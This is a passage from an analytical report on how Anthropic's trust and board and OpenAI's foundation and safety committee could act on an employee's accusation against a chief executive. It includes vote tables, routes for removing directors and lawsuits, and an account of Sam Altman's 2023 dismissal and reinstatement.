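Fortune (2026) quoted Fried, who has written a critical paper on corporate "guardians" such as OpenAI's nonprofit, as arguing that the restructuring left OpenAI's directors no more constrained than the board that briefly dismissed Altman in 2023. Fried sees this as a warning, because the paper argues that the guardians harmed both investors and the mission. But it is mildly encouraging for an employee with a well-founded accusation, since the obstacle is more likely to be persuading the directors than finding a legal power for them to use.

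### The seven seats at Anthropic

Yasmin Razavi's seat belonged to the preferred investors until the listing. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the general stockholder vote now decides her seat and those of the two Amodeis. The trust elects the other four directors, a right it has had since February 2026.

| Seat | Director in October 2026 | Elected before the listing by | Elected now by |
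|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Common stockholders | General stockholder vote |
| 2 | Daniela Amodei, president and chair | Common stockholders | General stockholder vote |
| 3 | Yasmin Razavi, partner at Spark Capital | Preferred investors | General stockholder vote |
| 4 | Reed Hastings, lead independent director | The trust | The trust |
| 5 | Vas Narasimhan | The trust | The trust |
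| 6 | Chris Liddell | The trust | The trust |
| 7 | Vacant | The trust | The trust |

Anthropic announced Narasimhan as the trust's appointee. It did not name the trust in its announcement about Liddell, so loops inferred by elimination that the trust had chosen him. Jay Kreps held the empty seat until he resigned in May 2026. The seat was still vacant on 28 October, when 凤凰网 listed the board's members, and it is unclear whether the trust has filled it since.

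### Ties, recusals and an empty seat

The table below shows what would happen if the board voted on whether to dismiss Dario Amodei, with his sister and Razavi both opposed. It assumes Delaware's default rule, which Anthropic's bylaws could make stricter. The votes for dismissal come first.

| Who takes part | Votes needed | All Class T directors favour dismissal | One Class T director opposes it |
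|---|---|---|---|
| **Four Class T directors in office** | | | |
| Everyone votes | 4 of 7 | Passes 4–3 | Fails 3–4 |
| Dario Amodei leaves | 4 of 6 | Passes 4–2 | Fails 3–3 |
| Both Amodeis leave | 3 of 5 | Passes 4–1 | Passes 3–2 |
| **Three Class T directors in office** | | | |
| Everyone votes | 4 of 6 | Fails 3–3 | Fails 2–4 |
| Dario Amodei stays but abstains | 4 of 6 | Fails 3–2 | Fails 2–3 |
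| Dario Amodei leaves | 3 of 5 | Passes 3–2 | Fails 2–3 |
| Both Amodeis leave | 3 of 4 | Passes 3–1 | Fails 2–2 |

With all four of the trust's seats filled, its directors can dismiss Dario Amodei even if he votes for himself, but all four must agree unless both he and his sister, Daniela Amodei, recuse themselves. Her recusal could therefore matter more than his, even though she is not the person accused.

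With one seat empty, as in October, the result depends on whether Dario Amodei leaves the room. If he stays and abstains, he still counts as present, and the motion would have three votes when it needed four. A chief executive could therefore appear to behave properly by abstaining and still keep his job. The other directors should ask him to leave before they vote, and record that he did.

The vacancy also makes it harder to reach a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting. Delaware's default quorum is a majority of all seats, normally including empty ones, so Anthropic needs four directors present. Four Class T directors could meet by themselves, but with only three, the board could not vote if the Amodeis and Razavi all stayed away.

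Razavi was thus the most important director to persuade in October. If she had joined Hastings, Narasimhan and Liddell, they would have had four of the six votes and could have dismissed Amodei whether or not he took part. She is a partner at Spark Capital, an investor in Anthropic. She might worry that dismissing a founder would lower the share price, though a hidden safety failure that came out later could cost investors more.

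### What the tie-breaking vote can do

Anthropic's old charter gave the chief executive a tie-breaking vote, except when he had a conflict of interest. That vote would make little difference to a motion to dismiss him, because a tied motion fails anyway. Amodei would not need a second vote to keep his job, and applying the conflict exception would not help his accusers, since the motion would still fail.

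The tie-break would matter more for motions that Amodei wanted to pass. Suppose the board split three to three on a motion to close an inquiry, or to hand it to the company's own lawyers. Without the tie-break, the motion would fail and the inquiry would continue, but Amodei could use the tie-break to pass it. If the inquiry was about him, the exception should prevent this, but someone would have to object, and the directors might disagree about whether he had a conflict of interest. If it was about another co-founder who was not a relative, he could plausibly say he had no conflict.

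While the seat was empty, the tie-break in effect gave the Amodeis and Razavi control of any ordinary decision the three agreed on. Loops urged the trust to fill the seat. It is unclear whether the charter Anthropic adopted at its listing kept the tie-break. If the trust has filled its fourth seat, this matters much less, because seven directors who all vote cannot tie.

### Replacing directors who decline to act

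If the Class T directors would not dismiss Amodei, the trustees could replace them. Zinner reported that trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote. If removing a director also takes a majority, three trustees must agree, whether the trust has four members or five. Only four were in office when Anthropic filed its prospectus, so two could have blocked a director's removal. With a fifth trustee, blocking a removal would take three.

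The number of directors the trustees must replace depends on who votes against dismissal. Suppose all seven board seats are filled and one Class T director votes against it, so the motion fails three to four. If the trustees remove that director and leave the seat empty, the next vote ties at three to three, or passes three to two if Amodei leaves. If they also appoint someone who supports dismissal, the motion passes four to three even if Amodei votes against it. On the October board, one such vote against dismissal would have left only two in favor, and the trustees would have needed two new directors to reach four.

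The trustees do not have a free choice over all four Class T seats. In its registration statement, Anthropic wrote that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors. The exception is the "designated" seat, because the board's nominating committee can send a change in that seat to a vote of employees. If the designated director sided with Dario Amodei, the trustees could replace the other three directors and still have only three votes. Three votes would be enough to remove him if both Amodeis left the meeting, but not if only Dario did.

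The trustees could avoid the employee vote by removing the designated director for misconduct. However, refusing to dismiss a chief executive would rarely qualify as misconduct, because directors are entitled to reach their own judgment in good faith. Helping to hide the evidence could qualify.

Removal may also become harder later. KSL reported that Anthropic's board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms once most of the co-founders have left and their special share has lapsed. Stockholders of a Delaware company can normally remove directors on such a board only for cause, so the trustees would find it harder to remove any Class T directors covered by the change.

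### How fast the trustees could move

If Anthropic's charter lets the trust act in writing, three trustees could remove a director the day they agreed to. Finding a replacement would take longer, because few people with the standing to join the board of such a valuable company would agree to do so within a week, during a dispute about its chief executive. By late October, the trust had left Kreps's seat empty for more than five months. That is not reassuring, though there was no public emergency then and the trust might move faster in a crisis.

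New directors would also have to make up their own minds, because they owe their duties to Anthropic, not to the trustees. They should not promise to dismiss anyone before seeing the evidence. The trustees could look for candidates with a record of independence but could not tell them how to vote.

Before any of this, the trustees would need to know that the accusation was credible, that the directors had heard it, and why they had not acted. The last is the hardest to establish, because if nobody proposed a vote, the minutes might show nothing. A director might also have declined to act for a good reason, such as having seen privileged legal advice that cleared Amodei. Trustees who removed that director based on an employee's letter could seriously harm the company and an innocent person. They would be wise to ask each Class T director for an explanation first, though this takes time and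 could warn the accused.

Amodei might learn of the plan anyway, because the trustees must consult the company on certain key matters, as Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023. They also wrote that the company, and groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough, could enforce the trust agreement. Either might sue, arguing that the trustees had departed from the trust's purpose. A separate voting agreement might limit which directors the trust can choose, according to loops, who had not seen the agreement's terms.

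A removed director could also sue. Delaware's Court of Chancery decides disputes about who is validly on a board, usually within weeks or months, and often orders the company not to make major changes in the meantime. The dispute would also quickly become public, since US rules give a listed company four business days to announce that a director has left or joined.

The trustees might not have to remove anyone. A director who knows that three trustees are ready to act may look at the evidence again, or resign. For this to work, the trustees have to be informed and in agreement before they approach the director, and the director has to believe they will act.

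### The two routes compared

| Route | Steps | Votes needed | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: dismissal by the existing board | Committee members take the evidence to OpenAI Group's board, which votes | 4 of 7, or 4 of 6 if Altman leaves; the committee has 3 | Taylor, Desmond-Hellmann and Ogunlesi all refuse |
| OpenAI: replacing a director first | The Foundation's board votes to replace an OpenAI Group director, then the new board votes on Altman | 5 of 9 at the Foundation, where the committee has 5; then 4 of 7 at OpenAI Group | One committee member disagrees; the Foundation's board has grown; the new director is not convinced |
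| Anthropic: dismissal by the existing board | A Class T director takes the evidence to the board, which votes | 4 of 7 with every seat filled; 4 of 6 with one empty, or 3 of 5 if Dario Amodei also leaves | One Class T director refuses; Amodei stays in the room; too few directors attend |
| Anthropic: replacing Class T directors first | Trustees establish why the directors refused, remove them, find successors and wait for a new board vote | Probably 3 trustees, then the same board majority | Trustees lack information or divide 2–2; employees reject a change to the designated seat; a court freezes the board |

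OpenAI's second route is probably faster because the people who would use it already attend board meetings and could supply a replacement from among themselves. Anthropic's trustees could reduce some of the difference in speed by filling the empty seat, if they haven't already, and by keeping a list of people willing to serve at short notice. This would be much easier before an accusation, because afterwards Amodei's supporters could say that the trustees had chosen the new director to get rid of him.

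## Who can override the trust or change the committee

Neither Dario Amodei nor Sam Altman can personally dismiss the people who might receive a report about him, but their allies have more options. At Anthropic, the co-founders and employees can probably override the trust if they act together, though they would struggle to do it secretly. At OpenAI, the Foundation's board decides who sits on the safety committee, but the four directors outside the committee would normally need a committee member's help to change its membership.

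If either body ignored a report, few people could go to court over it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have authority over OpenAI's nonprofit. Anthropic's stockholders, including some employees, can sue over the directors' conduct, but an ordinary employee has no clear way to sue the trustees.

### The stockholders' failsafe

Anthropic's lawyers designed the trust so that its powers could change. In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend them. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this last option a "kind of failsafe" and wrote that the required supermajority would grow over time.

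Without such a provision, nobody could correct a trust that had gone badly wrong, because the trustees choose their own successors and have no money in the company. But the provision is also a risk when the accused is the chief executive. If the trustees were about to replace directors who had protected him, his supporters could try to take away the trustees' power first.

The company and long-standing stockholders have a narrower right to enforce the trust. They can ask a court to make the trustees follow its terms, but this right does not let them change those terms.

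### Whether the trust was powerless

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the blog AI Lab Watch, argued that the trust might be powerless in practice. Anthropic had not published the size of the supermajority or explained who held the voting shares. If the founders and a few friendly investors could reach the threshold, the failsafe could weaken the trust even if nobody used it, because the trustees might never make an unwelcome decision for fear of losing their power.

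Stein-Perlman then obtained Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware and published the thresholds in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could meet them in either of two ways, and both became harder in November 2025.

| Votes needed to change the trust's rights in the charter | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First way: agreement of three groups | | |
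| Founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| Series A preferred stock, from the 2021 funding round | Majority | 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |
| Second way: all voting stock counted together, leaving out the trust's | 75% | 85% |

An amendment also needed the votes of 75% of the board. If that rule stayed the same when the board grew to seven, an amendment would need six directors, including at least three of the trust's four. Lichtenberg reported that the seven co-founders own about 240 million ordinary shares each. If they held equal amounts of the relevant stock before the listing, two who refused could have blocked the first way by keeping the vote below the founders' threshold.

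Stein-Perlman softened this criticism after learning more about who held the stock, tentatively calling the threshold "super reasonable". Someone independent of Anthropic had also explained that the right to enforce the trust was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules, though Stein-Perlman had not verified this. Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock, which eases another worry, that Anthropic's largest commercial partners might override the trustees to protect their investments. Zinner put their stakes after the listing at 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, so their lack of voting rights makes a large difference.

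The complaint about secrecy was stronger than the claim that the trust was powerless. But the thresholds are less reassuring when a report concerns a founder than when the dispute is with outside investors. The first way to override the trust depended on the founders, who are the accused's closest colleagues, and on investors who might fear a scandal.

It is also doubtful that the stockholders' power to override the trust was in the charter. loops read the version in force in early October 2026 and found no such power. That version required the trust's consent, as well as a supermajority, to turn the trust's share into ordinary stock. Stein-Perlman had noticed a similar protection in the earlier charter and could not reconcile it with the amendment rule. Delaware law also supports this doubt, because a charter amendment that harms the powers of one class of stock normally needs that class's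 approval, and the trust owns the only Class T share.

Loops therefore inferred that any way to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement. That would make sense legally, since stockholders who cannot change the powers of the Class T share might still be able to dissolve the trust that holds it or change how the trustees can vote the share.

On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic published the trust agreement with its registration statement. This met Stein-Perlman's main request after more than two years.

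The separate voting agreement that might have limited the trust's choice of directors probably matters less now, because private companies usually end such agreements when they list their shares.

### What the founders gained from the listing

Before the listing, Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve a new structure giving the seven founders control of most corporate votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The resulting Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote, which lets the founders choose three directors and defeat any proposal that needs a majority of that vote.

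It does not let the founders choose the trust's four directors. As Popular AI pointed out, the two powers should not be added together as if they were percentages of the same vote. The founders cannot amend the charter on their own either, because in Delaware a company's board has to propose an amendment before stockholders vote on it, and the trust elects most of the board.

The founders' majority makes it harder to give the trust new powers, even if the trust keeps the ones it has. Suppose a scandal persuaded the directors that the trust needed the power to halt model releases, as OpenAI's committee can. If that required a charter amendment, the founders could vote it down.

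Dario Amodei controls the Class F share jointly with six other founders, including his sister. The two of them would need two more founders for a majority. If the founders were deadlocked, the ordinary Class A vote would decide, and each founder's shares are only about 1.4% of the company, judging by Lichtenberg's figures. Rijo found that Amodei can also vote the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies. This gives him more influence over the Class A vote than his own shares do, but the outcome of a deadlock would still depend mostly on other people.

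### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. This reading relies on the employees' Class E shares, which carry no right to profits and can be voted only on limited matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections.

The "designated" board seat is the clearest support for Mowshowitz's claim, because employees may get to vote on the trust's choice for it. The trust chooses three of the other six directors and the founders choose three, so the designated director could decide a close vote on whether Dario Amodei keeps his job. The founders and employees could therefore block the trustees without amending anything.

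With the employees' help, the founders could reject a new director and so keep a friendly designated director in place. However, this would not let them choose a friendly replacement if the seat's current holder favoured dismissing Amodei.

Mowshowitz's claim may also cover changes to the trust itself. The old thresholds depended partly on preferred stock, which investors usually exchange for ordinary stock when a private company lists. Anthropic would then have needed new voters who could overrule the trustees in an emergency. Founders and employees are natural candidates because both are supposed to care about the mission. The claim therefore seems likely to be right about the trust's powers as well as the designated seat. But the founders' 50.1% would not be enough if Class E holders also had to agree.

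How well employees would protect the trust depends on what they know. If they had seen good evidence that Amodei hid a dangerous test result, many might refuse to help him. If the evidence was confidential, they might hear only that the trustees were attacking a successful chief executive. Most employees presumably own ordinary stock, so they also have a financial interest in the outcome. Amodei and the other founders are also their bosses. A secret ballot would make the vote a much better safeguard.

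Management can also influence who votes, because it decides whom to hire and dismiss. Rijo reported that employees lose their Class E shares if they join a competitor. If Anthropic dismissed someone after they reported a leader, and they then joined another AI company, they would lose their vote on the trust's protection.

Accused leaders and their allies would struggle to override the trust before it acted. A vote by thousands of employees would be hard to keep secret, and if ordinary stockholders also had to vote, the company would first have to send them information, which usually takes weeks. The trustees may be able to remove most Class T directors within a day, so they are safest investigating quietly and then moving quickly. Finding new directors could still give the founders time to respond.

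Lichtenberg explained that the founders will lose the Class F share, which gives them special voting power, if the number of founders at Anthropic stays below three for 90 days. At least five of the seven would have to leave, so this is unlikely to help anyone who reports a founder in the near future. The trust's share has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

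### Who can change OpenAI's safety committee

No stockholders have authority over OpenAI's committee. The OpenAI Foundation's directors appoint the committee's members, and under Delaware's default rules they can also replace them or rewrite its charter. Someone removed from the committee would remain a director and could still vote against Altman, but could no longer help to halt a release.

Committee members currently appear to hold five of the Foundation's nine seats, so with all nine directors present, the other four would need one committee member's vote to change the committee. If one committee member were absent, a four-to-four vote would fail, but the four could win by four to three if two were absent.

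Altman's allies could also change the balance gradually. If the Foundation added two directors without putting them on the committee, the board would have eleven members, and the six outside the committee could outvote the five on it. At least one committee member would probably have to support those appointments, but adding two respected directors is much easier to agree to than weakening a safety committee. Members who want to protect the committee should therefore consider who would have a majority after any new appointments, even when there is no current accusation.

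Investors have a more limited way to reduce some committee members' powers. The Foundation's right to remove OpenAI Group's directors is non-exclusive, which implies that some other stockholders can remove them too. If those stockholders removed D'Angelo, Nakasone or Seligman, that person would lose the right to inspect OpenAI Group's records and to vote on Altman's job. The removed director would stay on the Foundation's board and the safety committee, and the Foundation could reappoint them to OpenAI Group's board.

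The Foundation's directors would break the memorandum with California if they ended the committee's power to halt a release or excluded its chair from OpenAI Group's board meetings. Delaware's conditions also require advance notice to the state's attorney general of significant changes in corporate governance, so the directors would find it hard to dismantle the committee before either state could object.

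These conditions protect the position of chair more than the person who holds it. The board could replace Zico Kolter with another director who sits only on the Foundation's board, and the new chair would have the same rights. The board could also leave a vacancy unfilled or refuse to pay for staff. The committee could therefore lose the people willing to use its powers under the memorandum, even if those powers stayed the same.

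### Who could make the trustees act

The trust's record gives more reason to worry about inaction than about an override. The trust was due to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce that it had chosen Jay Kreps until May 2024. According to Stein-Perlman, the trust could elect three of the five directors from November 2024, but only in April 2026 did Anthropic announce that the trust's appointees had become a majority. The trustees may have had good reasons for the delays, but there is no public sign that anyone with a right to enforce the trust objected.

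A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees neglect their duties, so Delaware allows the trust agreement to name someone else who can. Anthropic's enforcers are the company and its large, long-standing stockholders. This works poorly for a report about the chief executive, because he runs the company. The board could decide to sue, but a board willing to take the trustees to court over an ignored report could usually deal with the report itself. An employee who owned some shares might join a group of stockholders that qualifies, but would be unlikely to qualify alone.

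They would also need to show that the trustees had broken a duty. Trustees who read an evaluator's letter and reasonably decided that the directors should handle it would have a good defence. A court might be less forgiving if the trustees had refused to open the letter, or had delayed because one of them hoped for a job at Anthropic.

A fellow trustee may be better placed to object. Trustees can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to remove another trustee for serious misconduct or a persistent failure to do their work. A trustee who took the report seriously would normally try to persuade the others first, because they vote on whether that trustee gets another term. The state attorney general can probably do little, because attorneys general supervise charities and the Delaware statute that Morley and colleagues cite covers trusts for noncharitable purposes.

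### When stockholders can sue

Stockholders can also sue to enforce the duty to balance competing interests that Delaware law places on Anthropic's directors, as directors of a public benefit corporation. In a listed company, the stockholders who sue must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the $88.91 closing price that Zinner reported for 20 November, $2 million was about 22,500 Anthropic shares.

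Some Anthropic employees may own enough stock to sue directly. They would generally need to have owned shares when the wrong happened, and stock awards not yet received as shares would not count. But if the directors were informed and had no personal interest in the decision, a court would require a stockholder to show that no sensible person could have approved it. The board would probably win if it had investigated a report and cleared Amodei, but it would struggle to show that it was informed if it had refused to look at the report.

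A stockholder does not always need $2 million in stock to sue. If Amodei had deliberately deceived the board, this could breach his ordinary duty of loyalty, and someone with a single share could bring a claim on the company's behalf. Before either kind of suit, the stockholder normally has to ask the board to sue, unless at least half of the directors could not judge that request impartially. If there were three Class T directors and the fourth Class T seat were empty, the Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi would be half of the board. Whether the stockholder could skip asking the board could then depend largely on whether a judge considered Razavi independent. If the fourth seat were filled, the stockholder would also have to cast doubt on the impartiality of a director elected by the trust.

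The ownership rule is much harder to meet at OpenAI Group because its shares are not listed. A suit over the balance between profit and mission requires 2% of the stock, which would be worth about $15 billion based on Not For Private Gain's estimate of the Foundation's stake. Even a large group of employees might struggle to reach that. Stockholders could still sue over deception or another breach of loyalty, but such cases can take years and would seldom stop misuse of a model in time.

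### What the attorneys general can do

OpenAI's nonprofit has public supervisors that Anthropic's trust lacks. California's attorney general oversees charities with assets in the state, can demand their records, and can sue over breaches of their charitable duties. Delaware's attorney general has similar authority because the nonprofit is incorporated there. California can also sue to enforce the memorandum.

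The memorandum is most useful if someone interferes with the committee's stated powers. If OpenAI released a model that the committee had halted, California would have a straightforward complaint. The state would have a weaker case if the committee took no action on a report that Altman had hidden a test result, because having the power to halt a release does not oblige the committee to use it. The attorney general might instead argue that the Foundation's directors had failed to look after the charity's mission, and could demand records to check whether they had.

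A member of the committee might be able to sue as well. California allows directors of its charities to sue over breaches of charitable duties. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the state's Supreme Court ruled that a director could continue such a case after her colleagues did not re-elect her. This rule would stop an accused leader's allies from ending a lawsuit by voting out the director who brought it. But the case concerned a California charity, and a court might apply Delaware's rules to the OpenAI Foundation.

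An employee is not a party to the memorandum and probably could not sue to enforce it. California sometimes lets a private person, known as a relator, bring a charity case with the attorney general's permission, but the state still controls whether the case proceeds. Sending the evidence to the attorney general is simpler, and SB 53 protects covered employees at both companies who make qualifying reports to that office. If the company retaliates, these employees can ask a court to order it to stop, but not to make the committee or the trust investigate.

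## What happened when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief technology officer took complaints about Sam Altman to directors who had the votes to dismiss him. The directors dismissed Altman on 17 November and agreed on 21 November to take him back. These events show what happened when a report reached people with full legal power to act on it, but they cannot show how OpenAI's safety committee would treat a similar report, because OpenAI did not create that committee until six months later.

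The nonprofit's board then had six members and controlled the whole company. Three worked at the company: Altman, Greg Brockman (president and board chair) and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist). The independent directors were the Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was not a director.

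Much of the detail comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. The jury ruled for OpenAI on 18 May 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but it decided only Musk's claims, not whether the directors had been right about Altman. The witnesses also had their own interests. Toner and McCauley were defending their decision, and Murati now runs another AI company. Sutskever put his remaining stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), which gave him a financial reason to soften his testimony about Altman.

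### What Sutskever and Murati gave the directors

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. In a sworn deposition in October 2025, which the LessWrong post *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* reproduces in part, he said he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. A series of departures eventually produced such a majority. The same complaint would probably have failed a year earlier, however good the evidence.

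Murati also had complaints about constant changes of priority and "chaos and churn", which she listed in September 2022, apparently for Altman himself. She and Sutskever discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever described his concerns to the independent directors. At least one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He responded with a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots, including messages between Altman and Brockman. Sutskever also alleged in the memo that Altman had subtly retaliated against her for giving him feedback. He wrote another critical memo about Brockman.

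Sutskever sent the memo about Altman only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email. He feared leaks, and testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". His caution made sense, since he was accusing two of the six directors. But disappearing messages are a poor way to deliver evidence that directors may later need to show investigators or a court, although copies survived in this case.

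Sutskever had advantages that few employees have. As a director, he could speak to the other directors as a colleague, knew how each was likely to vote, and had a vote himself.

### What the directors had not been told

The memo reached people who already distrusted Altman. Toner learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Toner said this did not surprise her, because she was used to the board not being very informed. She concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". OpenAI's leaders may have thought the launch too minor to mention, because the company had released ChatGPT as a research preview and did not expect it to become so popular.

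The complaints about safety reviews were more serious. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review potentially risky models before release. Toner testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without that board's approval, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*. When OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, also without a review, Altman told the directors that it did not need one. More generally, Toner said that Altman did not give the directors "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of the company's products.

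Futurism's *Under Oath* reported a similar incident from Murati's testimony. She said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. If her account is true, this is close to the case of a chief executive who conceals safety findings, because Altman was giving people false reasons for bypassing a review process the directors relied on.

Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley cited resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. She had doubted whether the directors could trust what Altman told them.

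Altman denied being dishonest, telling the jury that there had been misunderstandings and that "I was not trying to deceive the board", ABC7 News reported. He also disputed that the directors had fired him for lying. He blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, Piedmont Exedra reported.

### How far the directors checked the memo

Sutskever had not checked several of the memo's claims. One was that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever this, relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. Another claim was that Brockman's previous employer, the payments company Stripe, had essentially fired him. That also came from Murati, and Sutskever said it did not occur to him to check it with Brockman.

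Sutskever was just as incautious about the safety review. The memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior lawyer at OpenAI, thought about sending GPT-4 Turbo to the safety board. Murati had heard Altman's claim directly, but only Kwon could confirm what Kwon had said, and Sutskever never spoke to him. Doing so might have made this the strongest allegation in the memo. Under questioning, Sutskever also conceded that he had only thought he knew whether Altman wanted the review.

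Sutskever's memo suggested that the directors talk to certain people, including the research leader Bob McGrew. He did not know whether they had done so, and he did not recall discussing such interviews with them. By 2025 he thought secondhand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation". He had not learned anything that changed his view of Altman.

The directors did hear from Murati herself. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reported Toner's testimony that these conversations had been a significant factor in the decision. The directors therefore had a firsthand source, the documents she had saved, and their own experience of Altman. This was a reasonable basis for opening an inquiry, and perhaps for losing confidence in him, but it left them poorly equipped to answer staff who wanted to know exactly what he had done.

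The directors also had reasons to hurry. In October 2023 Toner had co-written a paper that mentioned criticism of OpenAI's safety measures. Altman raised it with her and discussed with Sutskever whether she should leave the board. Sutskever thought the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and said he had supported her removal at one point. According to *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*, Brockman had also wanted Toner removed, and had supported removing D'Angelo or partly excluding him from board business after Quora launched its own chatbot service. The remaining three critics could still have outvoted Altman and Brockman if Toner alone had left, but losing D'Angelo too would have tied the vote at two to two.

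### The vote and the explanation

On 16 November, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman the next day in a video call. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned as president.

The directors' only public explanation was that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and they gave no examples. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wanted to know why Altman had been removed. He testified that he received no details and that the board seemed "sort of amateur city", according to Lopatto. Altman has called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said that the directors gave him little justification either, Quartz (2026) reported.

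On Sunday 19 November the board issued a second statement, blaming Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency for undermining its ability to supervise the company. The board was a little clearer this time about why his conduct mattered, but it still described no incident. The directors seem to have been more open with Murati, who texted Altman early on Monday that they had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive.

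They may have held back to protect Murati and Sutskever, since almost any example from the memo would have pointed to one of them. Publishing unchecked allegations could also have led to a lawsuit. These are good reasons for discretion, but by holding back, the directors were asking hundreds of employees to accept the loss of a popular leader on trust.

### How they lost control of the company

Murati, the interim chief executive, soon turned against the board. According to Toner, she told the directors that she did not want the job unless they could "legitimize" their decision. Toner complained that Murati never told her team that her conversations with the board had helped cause Altman's dismissal. Toner also said that Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that her own position would shape the outcome.

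Murati and Sutskever may have wanted different outcomes. Sutskever testified that he thought termination was appropriate, whereas Murati described her concerns as "completely management related" and said she had been asking Altman to lead clearly. Someone who wants a leader to behave better will not necessarily defend firing him. The directors needed to know whether Murati supported the firing before they put her in charge.

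Over 14 hours on Sunday and Monday, Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages about his possible return. The messages indicate that she had rehired him. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

The board also briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic. By Sutskever's account, Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call that weekend about a plan for Anthropic to take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it, and the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. He did not know which side had approached the other first. Either way, the board probably had no settled plan for running OpenAI, since it was considering handing the company to a competitor.

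Meanwhile, Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any other OpenAI employee. The offer meant staff could leave without having to find jobs individually, and continue the same work under the same leaders. McCauley testified that she had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup".

More than 750 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. They objected to how the board had dismissed Altman and to its replacement of Murati "against the best interests of the company". Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever also signed. Both had brought the complaints about Altman and were now demanding his return. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reported that on Monday Sutskever publicly said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal and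 threatened to quit unless the board resigned.

Money probably mattered too. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares to investors at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. But the signatures do not show how many people were thinking of the money or believed Altman was innocent. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his equity.

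Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would go against its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. This is a defensible reading of a charity's duties, since the nonprofit existed to benefit humanity, not to preserve a business. But her reply did not help to calm people whose jobs were at stake, and it was unlikely to persuade them.

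On 21 November the board voted to reinstate Altman, with Sutskever in favour. Sutskever later told a jury he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 9* (2026). Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI investigated the accusations properly only after Altman had his job back. On 8 December 2023 a special committee of the board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal and the events around it. Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, who had joined the board in the deal that reinstated Altman, led the committee. WilmerHale read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors and executives. It examined the problems people had brought to the old board and others it found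 itself.

On 8 March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm also found that the directors had acted quickly and had not warned important stakeholders, conducted a full inquiry or let Altman respond, and that they had not expected their decision to destabilize the company. The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and returned him to the board.

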